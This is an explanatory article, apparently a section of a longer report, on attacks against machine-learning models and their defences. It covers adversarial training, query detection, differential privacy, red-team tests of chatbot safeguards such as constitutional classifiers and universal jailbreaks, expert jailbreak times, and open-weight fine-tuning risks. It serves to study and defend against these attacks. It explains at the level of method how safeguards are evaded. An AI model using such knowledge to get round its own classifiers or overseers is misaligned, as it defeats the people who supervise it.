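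Models that better resisted AutoAttack, which was run with access to the weights, also tended to better resist the black-box attacks, up to a plateau among the strongest few. The main exception was a model that combined a robust classifier with an ordinary one. It ranked second in the white-box tests, but transfer attacks prepared on ordinary surrogate models fooled it more often than they fooled several lower-ranked models. An operator who keeps the weights private should therefore also run transfer attacks, even after a good white-box result.

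### What benchmark distortions measure

Limits such as 4/255 and 16/255 come from a research convention. A small enough change leaves the right answer for a picture the same, so researchers can score millions of altered pictures automatically. Goodfellow describes this as a toy game, useful for basic research because it is clear and difficult, but not a model of practical security. In practice, a spammer can rewrite the whole message, someone trying to fool a camera can wear a mask, and a person who uploads forbidden pictures can crop or redraw them.

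The limits also don't match what people can see very well. Cornelius and colleagues print two altered photographs, one of an alp and one of a koala, with the same maximum change of 16. The damage is easy to see in the alp but not in the koala. For malware the measure means little, because an attacker can alter most of a program's code as long as the program still does its job.

Laboratory attackers also have advantages that real attackers often lack. They know which task the target performs, their surrogates have often been trained on the same public images, and they can send thousands of queries about one image without having their accounts closed. The 90% transfer rate therefore probably overstates what an outsider could achieve against a fraud detector trained on a bank's private records. Experiments can also understate the risk, because each one covers a fixed list of attacks, and a success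 rate of 3% may rise as soon as someone publishes a better attack. Finding out how often real attackers go to this much trouble requires observing live systems, and language model safeguards need separate tests.

The comparisons between access levels are more trustworthy than the rates themselves, because the attackers at every level face the same artificial limits.

### Training on attacks

Adversarial training is the most thoroughly tested defence against evasion. At each step of training, the developer attacks the current version of the model and then adjusts the weights so that it gets the attacked examples right. In symbols, the developer looks for the weights θ that achieve

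min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of *L*(*x* + δ, *y*; θ) ]

where δ is the attacker's change, ε the largest change allowed, and *y* the right answer. The inner part is the attack and the outer part is ordinary training. If the inner attack takes ten gradient steps, training takes roughly eleven times as much computation.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tracks how well defences hold up under attack. It relies mainly on AutoAttack, a fixed mixture of white-box and black-box attacks. Its standard test uses CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, with changes of up to 8/255. In April 2026 the leading model was right on 93.68% of unaltered pictures and 73.71% of attacked ones, while an undefended model on the same list scored 94.78% and 0%. The 2018 method that made adversarial training popular scored 44.04% under attack. The improvement since then has taken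 a lot of extra training data. The leading model, which dates from 2024, was trained with 300 million added synthetic pictures. On the harder CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, the best listed model is right on 75.22% of unaltered pictures and 42.66% of attacked ones.

The loss in ordinary accuracy depends on which undefended model is used for comparison. The leading defended model scores only 1.1 points below the undefended model on the leaderboard, but that undefended model is old. *VanillaBench* (2026), a study of this loss, uses an undefended reference for CIFAR-10 with 99.44% accuracy. The leading defended model scores nearly six points below that reference and makes about eleven times as many errors on honest inputs. The study also finds a substantial loss when the defended and undefended models share an architecture.

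A defence is worth using when the share of inputs that are attacked exceeds *c*/(*c* + *g*). With a loss of 1.1 points, this threshold is about 1.5%. With a loss of 5.8 points, it is about 7.2%, assuming the better undefended model also fails on every attacked picture. A photo app may never receive that many attacks, while a filter for forbidden images may receive more.

For the two ResNet-50 classifiers, *g*, the accuracy gained on adversarial inputs, was largest against the attacker with no access to the target. The results therefore don't suggest that a well-hidden model has less need of adversarial training. Adversarial training stopped about 87 in every 100 LGV transfer attacks, which need no access to the target, and 63 in every 100 score-based attacks. It stopped at most 36 in every 100 label-only attacks, because those succeeded less often in the first place. The need for adversarial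 training would be lower if attackers lacked good surrogates, for example because the training data are private and unusual.

Other training methods looked just as strong but later failed. Goodfellow explains one common reason, gradient masking. A defence that masks gradients leaves the attacker without a useful one, so white-box attacks fail, but the decision boundary is as close to the original picture as before and a transferred attack still crosses it. An attacker with less access then appears to do better than one with more, which is a sign that the white-box test was too weak. Two defences near the bottom of the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, which appeared at leading conferences in 2019 and 2020, have robust accuracies of 0.28% and 0.26%. Another scored 18.5% against AutoAttack and 7.4% after further testing. This is why the organisers of *RobustBench* invite outside researchers to try adaptive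 attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence, instead of relying on a fixed test.

### Transforming the input

Retraining a large model takes a lot of computation, so many developers have tried to clean the input instead. SHIELD, for example, compresses the image before classification. Others pass it through a trained noise remover or have an image generator redraw it. Developers can add such a step to an existing model within days. SHIELD had to run four classifiers for each answer, though simpler versions need much less computation.

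The benefit depends heavily on which attack the experimenters choose. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, a classifier with a noise remover misclassified 5.9% of the pictures from the basic transfer attack and 73.6% of those from the newer one. A classifier protected by an image generator misclassified 8.7% and 41.3%, respectively. The attackers had the same access in both cases, since neither attack used any queries.

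A transformation also protects less when the attacker knows about it. Djilani and colleagues cite earlier work in which preprocessing made black-box attacks seven times less effective when the attacker was unaware of it, but attacks that took it into account overcame it easily. SHIELD's 1.7% accuracy against a fully informed attacker fits this pattern. By Kerckhoffs's principle these are weak defences, because they depend largely on a secret that attackers can discover. They may still be worth having against careless attackers, as long as the operator doesn't count on them where a successful attack would do severe harm.

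### Limiting answers and watching queries

Interface defences limit what outsiders can learn from a model without changing the model itself. The simplest is to remove scores from the output. On the adversarially trained ResNet-50, this would force an attacker to switch from the Square attack, which succeeds 16.1% of the time, to SignFlip, which succeeds 4.3% of the time. That is a large reduction for a measure that takes an afternoon to introduce. As with the lender, however, customers who need the scores would lose them.

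Rounding the scores is a milder defence. If the service reports only whole percentages, a search that relies on changes of a hundredth of a percentage point fails, but an attacker can still see a fall from 98% to 95%. Operators can also shift the scores deliberately. Djilani and colleagues describe a way to do this that misleads score-based attacks, keeps the decisions accurate and makes the reported confidence more realistic. Neither measure affects an attacker who uses only labels or a surrogate model.

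How much a rate limit helps depends on how an attack's success rate grows with the number of queries. Suppose an image service allows each account 100 label-only queries a day, and an attack succeeds at the illustrative rates below.

| Queries per picture | Success | One account | Ten accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 1 day | First day |
| 500 | 35% | 5 days | First day |
| 1,000 | 45% | 10 days | 1 day |
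| 5,000 | 70% | 50 days | 5 days |

When success rises quickly and then levels off, as it does here, even a strict query limit leaves some pictures open to attack on the first day. An attacker who needs only one success can try different pictures until one works, so the limit is more useful against someone who has to alter a specific picture. Extra queries may also add little when the model is robust. When Djilani and colleagues doubled the query budgets of two combined attacks on their adversarially trained model, one success rate rose from 13.8% to 14.1% and the other from 32.7% to 37.8%.

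Query-sequence detection identifies attacks by their pattern of queries. A score-based or label-only attack sends many slightly different versions of one picture, which few customers ever do. The detector computes a compact fingerprint of each query, compares it with those of earlier queries, and rejects the query or bans the account if the match is too close. *Blacklight*, a well-known detector from 2020, keeps one store of fingerprints for all accounts, so opening more accounts does not help an attacker. In its developers' tests, it caught one of the classic label-only attacks after fewer than 40 queries on average, when the attack needs thousands. They estimated that the fastest successful attack would take about three years against it. Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) have since shown, in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, that adaptive attacks defeat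 the published detectors of this kind.

Detection also has drawbacks. The store must hold every recent query, which may be a privacy problem in a hospital, and honest users sometimes send near-duplicates, such as successive frames from a security camera or several attempts to photograph the same receipt. If the detector rejects one honest query in a thousand, a service that receives ten million a day turns away 10,000 of them. Detection also misses transfer attacks, because they send only the finished picture and not a sequence of similar queries.

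### Copying the model

The defences against extraction work on the same principles, but the measure of success is how often the copy agrees with the original. As a rule of thumb from statistical learning theory, a simple linear copy trained on *n* randomly chosen labelled inputs with *d* features disagrees with the original on roughly *d*/*n* of new inputs. For the lender with 20 features, that means

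- about 80% agreement after 100 labels,
- about 90% after 200,
- about 99% after 2,000.

The last few percentage points of agreement with the target take the most queries. An attacker who chooses queries carefully does much better, as in the 400-query attack on the lender. Large neural networks need far more labels, but their curves usually flatten in a similar way. A limit of 100 queries a day would delay a near-perfect copy by days or weeks but a rough one by only a day, and a rough copy may be enough to prepare evasion. Goodfellow notes that an attacker who trains a surrogate on separate data depends partly on luck, whereas one who trains it on the target's own answers can improve the odds with more effort.

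Adding random noise to the lender's scores makes each query less informative. The number of queries it takes to estimate the weights to a given precision grows with the square of the noise, so doubling the noise roughly quadruples the queries needed. Noise too small to change any decision leaves the labels intact, so the slower attack that uses only labels still works. Honest customers get the same noisy scores, so this defence is most useful for services whose customers need only approximate scores, such as a traffic forecast.

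Watermarking helps an owner detect copying but does not prevent it. The owner trains the model to give particular odd answers to a secret set of inputs, and later tries those inputs on a suspected copy. Suppose there are 20 secret inputs and ten possible answers. If an unrelated model gives each odd answer one time in ten, it will match at least half of them with a probability of about seven in a million, so that many matches would be good evidence of copying. Finding no match proves little, because a copy picks up the odd behaviour only if the attacker's queries happened to expose it, and later training may weaken it. The owner must also be able to query the suspected copy, which is impossible if a competitor uses it internally. Watermarks are therefore most useful to an owner who could sue or close an account, and of almost no use against an anonymous attacker abroad.

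### Recovering training data

The simplest attack on training data is membership inference, which means working out whether a particular record was in the training set, as in the example of the infected patient. Researchers test this as a game. They flip a coin to decide whether the attacker receives a record from the training set or a new one from the same source, and the attacker guesses which. Random guessing is right half the time, so Salem and colleagues measure the attacker's advantage:

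advantage = 2 × (probability of a correct guess) − 1

An advantage of 0 means the model reveals nothing, and 1 means the attacker is always right. The average can hide serious leaks. Suppose an attack is no better than a coin toss for 98% of patients but always right for the other 2%, perhaps because they have rare conditions. Its overall accuracy is 51% and its advantage only 0.02, yet it exposes 200 of every 10,000 patients with certainty. Salem and colleagues therefore also mention a stricter measure, the share of members an attack identifies while wrongly labelling very few non-members as members.

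Access affects privacy attacks differently from evasion. Models tend to be more confident about examples from their training, so the most obvious clue that a patient's record was used in training is the model's confidence in the right answer. A service that returns scores reveals this clue to anyone who knows the patient's true diagnosis. A service that returns only labels shows whether the model is right but not how confident it is, which is a much weaker clue. Someone with the weights can calculate the same confidence and also inspect the model's internals, so the best white-box attack can't be worse than the best black-box one. But since scores already reveal the main clue, the step from labels to scores may matter more for privacy than the step from scores to weights. Hiding scores would then protect privacy better than an operator might guess from the evasion results, although an attacker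 can still copy the model and study the copy.

Laboratory tests of membership attacks also favour the attacker. According to Salem and colleagues, most of these attacks assume that the attacker has other data much like the training set, and can use it to train similar models and learn how they treat members and non-members. A health insurer might have such data, but a curious neighbour would not. Tests on randomly chosen records measure the risk to a typical person, while tests on records chosen by the attacker measure the worst case.

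Differential privacy is the main defence with a mathematical guarantee. It requires that adding or removing any one record barely changes which model the training is likely to produce. Formally, for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one record, and any set *S* of possible models,

Pr[training on *D* gives a model in *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[training on *D*′ gives a model in *S*]

Here ε is the privacy budget, which is unrelated to the ε that limits changes to a picture. A smaller budget means stronger privacy. The developer usually provides this privacy by limiting each record's influence on every training step and then adding random noise.

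The definition limits how accurate membership inference can be. If the two datasets are equally likely beforehand, no observation of the finished model can make one more than e^ε times as likely as the other, so the attacker is right with probability at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε).

| Privacy budget ε | Attacker is right at most | Advantage at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.05 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.46 |
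| 3 | 95.3% | 0.91 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.999 |

With a budget of 8, differential privacy guarantees almost no protection, although actual attacks may be much less successful than the guarantee allows. A smaller budget requires more noise, which makes the model less accurate. Accuracy tends to drop most for groups with few records, because the model can learn less from each record. Differential privacy also does not protect against the other attacks. A competitor can copy a differentially private model as easily as any other, and a spammer can still evade it.

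### Which defences survive release of the weights

The ceiling on membership inference holds for any attacker, including one who has the weights, because it comes from limiting what training puts into them. Most of the other defences depend on the attacker having to go through the operator to reach the model.

| Defence | While the model stays behind an interface | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
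| Adversarial training | Reduces evasion, especially by transfer | Still reduces evasion, but less |
| Input transformation | Stops some uninformed attackers | Adds little once attackers know of it |
| Hidden, rounded or perturbed scores | Slow down evasion and copying | No effect |
| Rate limits | Slow down evasion and copying | No effect |
| Query-sequence detection | Catches attackers who don't adapt | No effect |
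| Watermarking | Helps to identify copies | May help, unless further training removes it |
| Differential privacy | Limits recovery of training data | Same guarantee |

Anyone who holds a model's weights can undo its adversarial training in a private copy, but that does not help them attack somebody else's system. If a city uses a published classifier in its traffic cameras, the attacker has to fool the city's copy, which still has its adversarial training. However, the published weights let the attacker use gradients, which raised the success rate against the adversarially trained ResNet-50 from 16.1% to 43.8%.

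An operator can hide scores or tighten a rate limit on the day an attack begins, but has to choose adversarial training and differential privacy before or during training, because adding them later means retraining the model. Once the weights have leaked, retraining cannot protect the copies already in circulation. An operator who expects a model to move to users' devices, or who doubts that its weights will stay secret, therefore has to build in the durable defences while the model's exposure is still low.

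## Red-team tests: how well safeguards stop misuse

A program can score attacks on an image classifier because every picture has a right answer. A chatbot that should help with chemistry homework but not with chemical weapons is harder to test, since people can phrase a harmful request in many ways and somebody has to judge how much each answer would help. Developers therefore rely on red-teaming, in which skilled people or automated attackers act as malicious users. The organisers set a target, such as a list of questions the model should refuse, and usually a time limit and a reward. If somebody reaches the target, the organisers learn how much effort it took. If nobody does, they learn only that the safeguards withstood these attackers for the time they had, much as a safe's rating gives the number of minutes it can resist a break-in.

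Most large tests look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions in a field. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, argue that universal jailbreaks are the main concern, because a novice who wants to build a weapon needs help with many steps and can't tell a wrong answer from a right one. Suppose a project has ten steps and the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a full answer at each. The chance of getting all ten is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. This calculation overstates the protection, because it assumes that the attacker can't retry a failed step or find the answer elsewhere.

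The programmer Simon Willison objected to this goal because a jailbreak that works on only some of the questions would also reveal worrying gaps. His objection is strongest for harms that require only one or two answers, such as a single piece of malicious code. A test that counts only universal jailbreaks would miss most successful attacks of that kind.

### What each layer catches

Operators of public chatbots usually combine several safeguards, because each one misses something. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), which describes how the company prepared its GPT-6 Astra model for release, lists refusal training, classifiers that monitor the conversation, and offline detection of abuse. The worked example in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) adds identity checks, account bans, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and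 daily updates that block newly found jailbreaks.

| Safeguard | What it catches | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Plain harmful requests and familiar jailbreaks | New jailbreaks |
| Input classifier | Harmful requests, before the model answers | Requests that look innocent |
| Output classifier | Harmful answers, while the model is writing them | Answers that look innocent out of context |
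| Monitoring across conversations | Repeated attempts and projects split into small pieces | Attackers who spread their work over unconnected accounts |
| Account bans | People who keep trying | People who can easily open another account |
| Patching | Jailbreaks that someone has reported or detected | Jailbreaks that attackers keep to themselves |

Refusal training changes the chatbot itself, whereas classifiers are separate models that scan traffic and block some of it. An operator can retrain a classifier without touching the chatbot, so updates are much quicker. Monitoring is slower than a classifier but can use more evidence, and monitoring records can also help an operator notice distillation. OpenAI is also more cautious with accounts it has assessed as higher risk.

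### The constitutional classifiers

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first large test of such classifiers in early 2025. Its researchers began with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the classifiers should block and allow. For example, the list for chemical weapons allows explanations of school chemistry and forbids help with obtaining restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training then wrote thousands of harmful and harmless exchanges based on the list. The researchers translated and reworded these, added known jailbreaks, and trained one classifier on inputs and another on outputs. They can cover a new danger by editing the list and repeating the process.

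The best-known results come from two different versions of the system, and neither version achieved all of them.

| | Prototype | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Test | 183 active red-teamers over two months | 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts |
| Result | No universal jailbreak | Success rate cut from 86% to 4.4% |
| Effect on ordinary users | Refused about 44% of traffic | Refused 0.38 percentage points more traffic |
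| Extra computation | High | 23.7% |

To test the prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to obtain answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours trying (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). An answer counted if it contained at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. None of the 113 reports contained qualifying answers to all ten questions, though nine contained them for more than six. When the researchers required full detail, no report contained qualifying answers to more than five.

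Some of the conditions favoured the attackers, who knew how the system worked and found out which of their answers had passed. But Anthropic paid for answers with only half the detail, so the attackers had little reason to look for more complete ones. The refusal rate matters more, because a chatbot that refused everything would pass any test of this kind, and refusing 44% of users' requests makes passing easier.

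The researchers also replayed a sample of the red-teamers' prompts against different combinations of safeguards. About 16% succeeded against a model with no safeguards. This figure was probably low because many red-teamers had changed the questions to get past the classifiers. Refusal training reduced it to 14%, adding the input classifier reduced it to 2%, and adding the output classifier reduced it to 0.5%. The output classifier stopped about three-quarters of what the input classifier let through, which suggests that the two do not simply make the same mistakes.

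Anthropic's web post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which shares its title with the paper, gives the exact success rate for the later version. Refusals rose by about 19 in a sample of 5,000 conversations, too few to rule out chance, though the paper reports a more noticeable increase for questions about chemistry.

An attacker who can retry has a better chance of success than the 4.4% rate per prompt. If each attempt were independent, the attacker would have a 36% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries and an 89% chance in fifty. On average, about 22 prompts would be blocked before one got through. Banning an account after five blocked prompts would cut its chance of any success to about 20%. Classifiers and bans therefore work better together, much as hidden scores and identity checks do against extraction.

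In February 2025, Anthropic opened a guarded version of Claude to the public for a week and challenged visitors to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. According to the post, 339 people took part and spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. No one succeeded in the first five days. In the last two, four participants got Claude to answer all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

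The larger number of testers may not be the reason the public succeeded where the smaller group had failed, because the public faced different questions and probably a less strict system, since the prototype had been too strict for normal use. Participants could also check their answers with an automatic grader, which a real attacker can't do, and Anthropic did not update the classifiers during the week, which it could do in a real deployment. The challenge shows that a clean result from thousands of hours of private testing may not hold when the testers and conditions change.

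### The successors of 2025 and 2026

Anthropic's researchers later found that the first design had weaknesses because it examined questions and answers separately. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the replacements they built. An exchange classifier reads each answer together with its question. It resists attacks better than the original pair of classifiers but uses about 50% more computation. The researchers then put a small classifier in front of a larger one. The small one examines every exchange and passes on only the suspicious ones, about 10% of traffic, so its false alarms use some extra computation but don't block anyone.

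The team tested each design with a reward programme and eight questions. They counted a jailbreak as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
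| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 |
| Two-stage classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |

The rate halved, but the counts are small. If the first two designs were equally strong, a gap at least this large in favour of the exchange classifier would still appear about a quarter of the time. The questions and rewards also changed before the third test. Discovery times also favour the exchange classifier, but there are even fewer of them. Testers found four universal jailbreaks in the oldest design, taking 27 hours on average, and one in the exchange classifier, which took 100 hours.

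No participant in the reward programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage design that gave answers about as detailed as an unguarded model's. But Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and substantial effort. An operator who looked only at the programme's results would have been too confident. Red-team results depend heavily on who takes part, and recruiting more people of average skill may not reveal what a few specialists would.

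For the final version, the team added a probe, a very small classifier that reads the chatbot's internal calculations as it writes an answer. The chatbot does those calculations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. The complete system needs about a fortieth of the exchange classifier's computation. When the team ran it silently alongside real traffic, it flagged 0.05% of exchanges. On a service with ten million exchanges a day, that would interrupt 5,000, compared with 38,000 at the 0.38% that the earlier version added. After more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, nobody had found a universal jailbreak. The system has had less testing than the 2025 prototype, but it is practical for a company to run.

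A successful jailbreak can also make the model less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions, of which it normally answers 74.2% correctly. Its accuracy fell to 32.3% under one jailbreak, not far above the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions, and to 49% under another. This difference suggests that attackers can find jailbreaks that reduce accuracy less. A test that measures only whether the model complied would score both jailbreaks as equally successful.

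### How long an expert needs

Companies choose the conditions of their own tests, so outside testers provide a useful check. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has examined more than 30 advanced AI systems since 2023. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says that its experts found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards they tested. The time this took varied enormously.

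| System | Requests | Date | Expert time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed model | Biological misuse | 2024–2025 | 10 minutes |
| Unnamed model released six months later | Biological misuse | 2024–2025 | Over 7 hours |
| One recent model | Biological misuse | Late 2025 | About 5 hours |
| The same recent model | Other harmful requests | Late 2025 | About 10 minutes |
| Another company's recent model | Biological misuse | Late 2025 | About 30 minutes |
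| GPT-5.5 | Malicious cyber requests | April 2026 | 6 hours |

Davies (2025), a member of the institute's staff, gave the two late-2025 comparisons in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* and called the time to an attack a "pretty rough metric". The first test in the table used a jailbreak that was already public, but the second required the experts to invent one. A single team's time also depends on its luck and experience, and the institute expects a novice would take far longer than seven hours.

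GPT-5.5 is the only named system with a published time. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* system card calls the safeguards it was released with the company's strongest to date. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute's jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking whether the final version held. The six-hour figure therefore applies to an earlier version, and nobody outside the company has published a figure for the version customers received.

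OpenAI has since reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. These percentages can't be converted into expert hours, because a fixed set of attacks tests how well a model handles methods its developer already knows, while expert hours measure the time spent finding a new one.

Safeguards also do not improve simply because models become more capable. In data from a public competition, the institute found that differences in capability explained only about a tenth of the variation in resistance to attack. It attributes most of the improvement to the money and work that companies put into defences, usually against biological misuse first. A model's exposure is therefore a poor guide to how well it is protected, and a finding such as "a jailbreak takes seven hours" applies only to a particular kind of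 request.

### The same effort, spent sooner

Exposure determines how quickly outsiders put in the hours that a jailbreak takes. Suppose that each hour of searching has the same small chance of success, λ. If *n* people each search for *h* hours a week, the probability that at least one has succeeded after *t* weeks is

1 − e^(−λ*nht*)

and the average wait is 1/(λ*nh*) weeks. Anthropic's public challenge produced one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours, so λ was very roughly 1/3,700. Suppose also that one user in a thousand spends an hour a week looking for jailbreaks.

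| People with access | Hours of searching a week | Average wait for a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 employees of verified partners | 1 | 71 years |
| 1 million users | 1,000 | 26 days |
| 100 million users | 100,000 | 6 hours |

Safeguards that could last for decades if only partners can use the model may fail within a day of its public release. With 100 million users, outsiders would repeat the two-month test of the 2025 prototype in about eight hours.

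The exact waits are unreliable because they rest on a single success and because λ varies greatly between people, as the institute's experts demonstrate. One skilled and determined partner would shorten the 71 years to weeks or days. In a large crowd, many people try the same tricks, so later hours add less than early ones. Patching also restarts the search. Still, these corrections would have to be very large to close the gap between the first and last rows.

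Exposure also matters because jailbreaks are easy to share. Clymer and colleagues point out that people with no plans to misuse the assistant may still find jailbreaks and share them. Someone who does want to cause harm then needs no skill in jailbreaking. An operator therefore has to plan for the best jailbreak any user might publish, even if nearly all users are harmless.

### From effort to expected harm

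Red-team hours are hard to use in a decision until someone connects them to harm. Clymer and colleagues make this connection in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Their example is about novices with less than $30,000 who spend at least two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm with an AI assistant's help.

The developer asks experts to write a representative set of harmful requests. Red-teamers try to get answers to them, and the developer records how long each evasion takes. Bans would interrupt this work, so the developer doesn't enforce them, but it tells red-teamers when they would have lost their accounts and adds time to their totals. A separate team works out how much to add by measuring how long it takes to get a new account despite the identity checks.

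The expected harm per year is

*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* is the average damage from a successful attempt, *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after time *t*, and *f*(*t*) describes how long attackers are willing to keep going. The developer calculates *R* once without the assistant and once with the safeguarded assistant. The difference is the harm the assistant adds.

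The red-team results enter through *p*. Suppose an attacker can get *Q* answers a day from an unprotected assistant, so *r* answers take *r*/*Q* days. If evading the safeguards for those answers takes a further *E*(*r*) days, then

*p* with safeguards, at time *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) = *p* without safeguards, at time *r*/*Q*

Safeguards thus don't make any answer less useful. They delay it, and some attackers run out of time.

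In this example with invented numbers, every attacker gives up after 100 working days. Without the assistant, each day adds 0.02 percentage points to the chance of success, for a total of 2%. With an unprotected assistant, the attacker gets two answers a day, and each day adds 0.1 points, for a total of 10%. Safeguards add half a day of jailbreaking per answer. The operator also bans an account after every two harmful answers, and replacing it takes two days, which adds another day per answer.

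One answer now takes two days instead of half a day, so the attacker gets 50 answers in 100 days. An unprotected assistant would give that many in 25 days, so the attacker's chance of success is 2.5%. That is only half a percentage point above the 2% chance without the assistant. If a successful attack causes $200 million of damage, the assistant adds $1 million of expected harm per attempt.

Suppose next that one attacker a year has access when only verified partners can use the assistant, and 20 a year have access when it is public. Clymer and colleagues estimate a single number of attempts, so varying that number by access extends their model.

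| Access | Published jailbreak | Answers before each ban | Answers in 100 days | Chance of success | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partners | No | 2 | 50 | 2.5% | $1 million |
| Public | No | 2 | 50 | 2.5% | $20 million |
| Public | Yes | 2 | 67 | 3.3% | $53 million |
| Public | Yes | 4 | 100 | 5% | $120 million |

Opening the service to the public multiplies the number of attackers by 20, but it can multiply the harm by 53, because a published jailbreak also saves each attacker half a day per answer. Slower bans more than double the harm further. If only partners had access and no jailbreak were published, halving the speed of bans would add less than $2 million in harm. Fast bans therefore prevent much more harm in the public service, even though each attacker loses the same amount of time. The $200 million damage estimate affects every row equally, so the operator can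 compare access levels and ban policies even if the estimate is inaccurate.

When an attack takes months, the operator also has time to react after a jailbreak appears. In one simulation by Clymer and colleagues, the risk took three months to pass the acceptable limit after a universal jailbreak removed all protection. Their hypothetical developer promises to respond within one month, if necessary by restricting access. Such a promise doesn't help against harms that an attacker can cause within days, which Clymer and colleagues leave as an open problem.

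Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. Experts have to guess how many people will attempt misuse and how likely each is to succeed, because no red team can measure either. The calculation treats attempts as independent and their number as fixed, although a widely known jailbreak might tempt more people to try. It also leaves out skilled, well-funded groups. It is useful mainly because it makes a developer state these guesses openly, so that others can dispute them one at a time.

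### When anyone can hold the weights

For a model with open weights, *E*(*r*) falls almost to zero. The UK AI Security Institute reports that attackers can remove the refusals cheaply and can also switch off any classifiers around the model. In the example, 20 attackers with an unprotected assistant would each have a 10% chance of success, and the added harm would be $320 million a year. Hostile fine-tuning could raise this figure, because it can teach a model new skills as well as remove its refusals.

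*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, distinguishes safety cases based on a model's inability to help with misuse from those based on controls around a capable model. Developers can use either argument while a model stays behind an interface. After they publish the weights, they can rely only on inability, and they have to show it for the most dangerous version anyone could plausibly make.

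OpenAI tested how dangerous an attacker could make gpt-oss before it released two open-weight versions, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could. For biology, they gave it web access and trained it by trial and error on tasks related to creating biological threats. For cybersecurity, they trained it to solve practice hacking challenges in a coding environment. The resulting models still scored below OpenAI o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below "High", the level at which its rules call for stronger safeguards.

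OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) also compares gpt-oss with other open models. On most of the biology tests, at least one of those models already scored about as well as gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might slightly increase the biological capabilities available to the public but would not substantially advance them.

These tests are much more informative than a jailbreak test would have been, because OpenAI has better training tools and more expertise than nearly any attacker. But OpenAI was testing its own model, which it wanted to release. The results also only show what attackers could do in August 2025, and the weights will still be in circulation when fine-tuning methods have improved.

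Comparing a model with other open models calls for more caution than comparing it with a fixed danger level. If every developer may release a model slightly more capable than the best one available, small increases that each look harmless can add up to a large one. Ten releases that each increase a capability by 5% increase it by 63% in total. A fixed limit such as "High" prevents this, as long as the developer doesn't raise the limit.

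Developers can also try to make a model's inability last by filtering texts about subjects such as dangerous pathogens out of its training data. Someone who later strips the model's refusals then gets little dangerous knowledge from it. The UK AI Security Institute sees early evidence that filtering can work without harming useful abilities, but finds it unclear how precisely developers can target it. The main obstacle, as Clymer and colleagues note, is that much dangerous knowledge also has harmless uses, so a filter strict enough to protect the public may make the model less useful to medical researchers. An attacker can also fine-tune the model on the missing texts or paste them into a prompt, so filtering helps most when those texts are hard to find.

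Unlearning, an attempt to erase particular knowledge after training, costs far less than training a new model on filtered data. But Clymer and colleagues say current methods are fragile and attackers can get around them. This is a minor problem for a model behind an interface, where other safeguards remain, but a serious one for a model that anyone can fine-tune.

Tamper resistance aims to make a model's weights hard to alter, so that fine-tuning either fails to restore a forbidden ability or ruins the model. It is naturally measured by how much data, computing and expertise an attacker needs to undo the protection. A fair test has to include attackers who know how the protection works and can try many training methods. The institute has seen less progress for open-weight models than for closed ones, even in exploratory academic work. No developer can yet use tamper resistance to justify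 publishing the weights of a model that would otherwise be too dangerous to release.

In the institute's tests, experts took far longer to jailbreak well-defended closed models than open-weight ones, 15 times as long according to the published summary of Davies's talk. But closed models with weak safeguards took only about as long as the open ones. Keeping the weights private lets a developer protect a model, but some developers do little to protect theirs.

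Even strong safeguards on closed models may only delay misuse. The institute's December 2025 report cites estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by four to eight months. If that lag persists, an ability that classifiers and bans guard today could be available in an open model without those safeguards within a year. The institute calls the interval an "adaptation buffer", in which hospitals, software companies and governments can prepare for attackers to gain the ability.

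## Live systems: tests, measurements and recorded attacks

Unlike recruited testers, the people who attack a deployed model keep their methods secret and stop once they have what they want. Evidence about them comes from researchers who test commercial interfaces, scans that count reachable models, and companies that describe attacks on their own services.

### What commercial interfaces gave away

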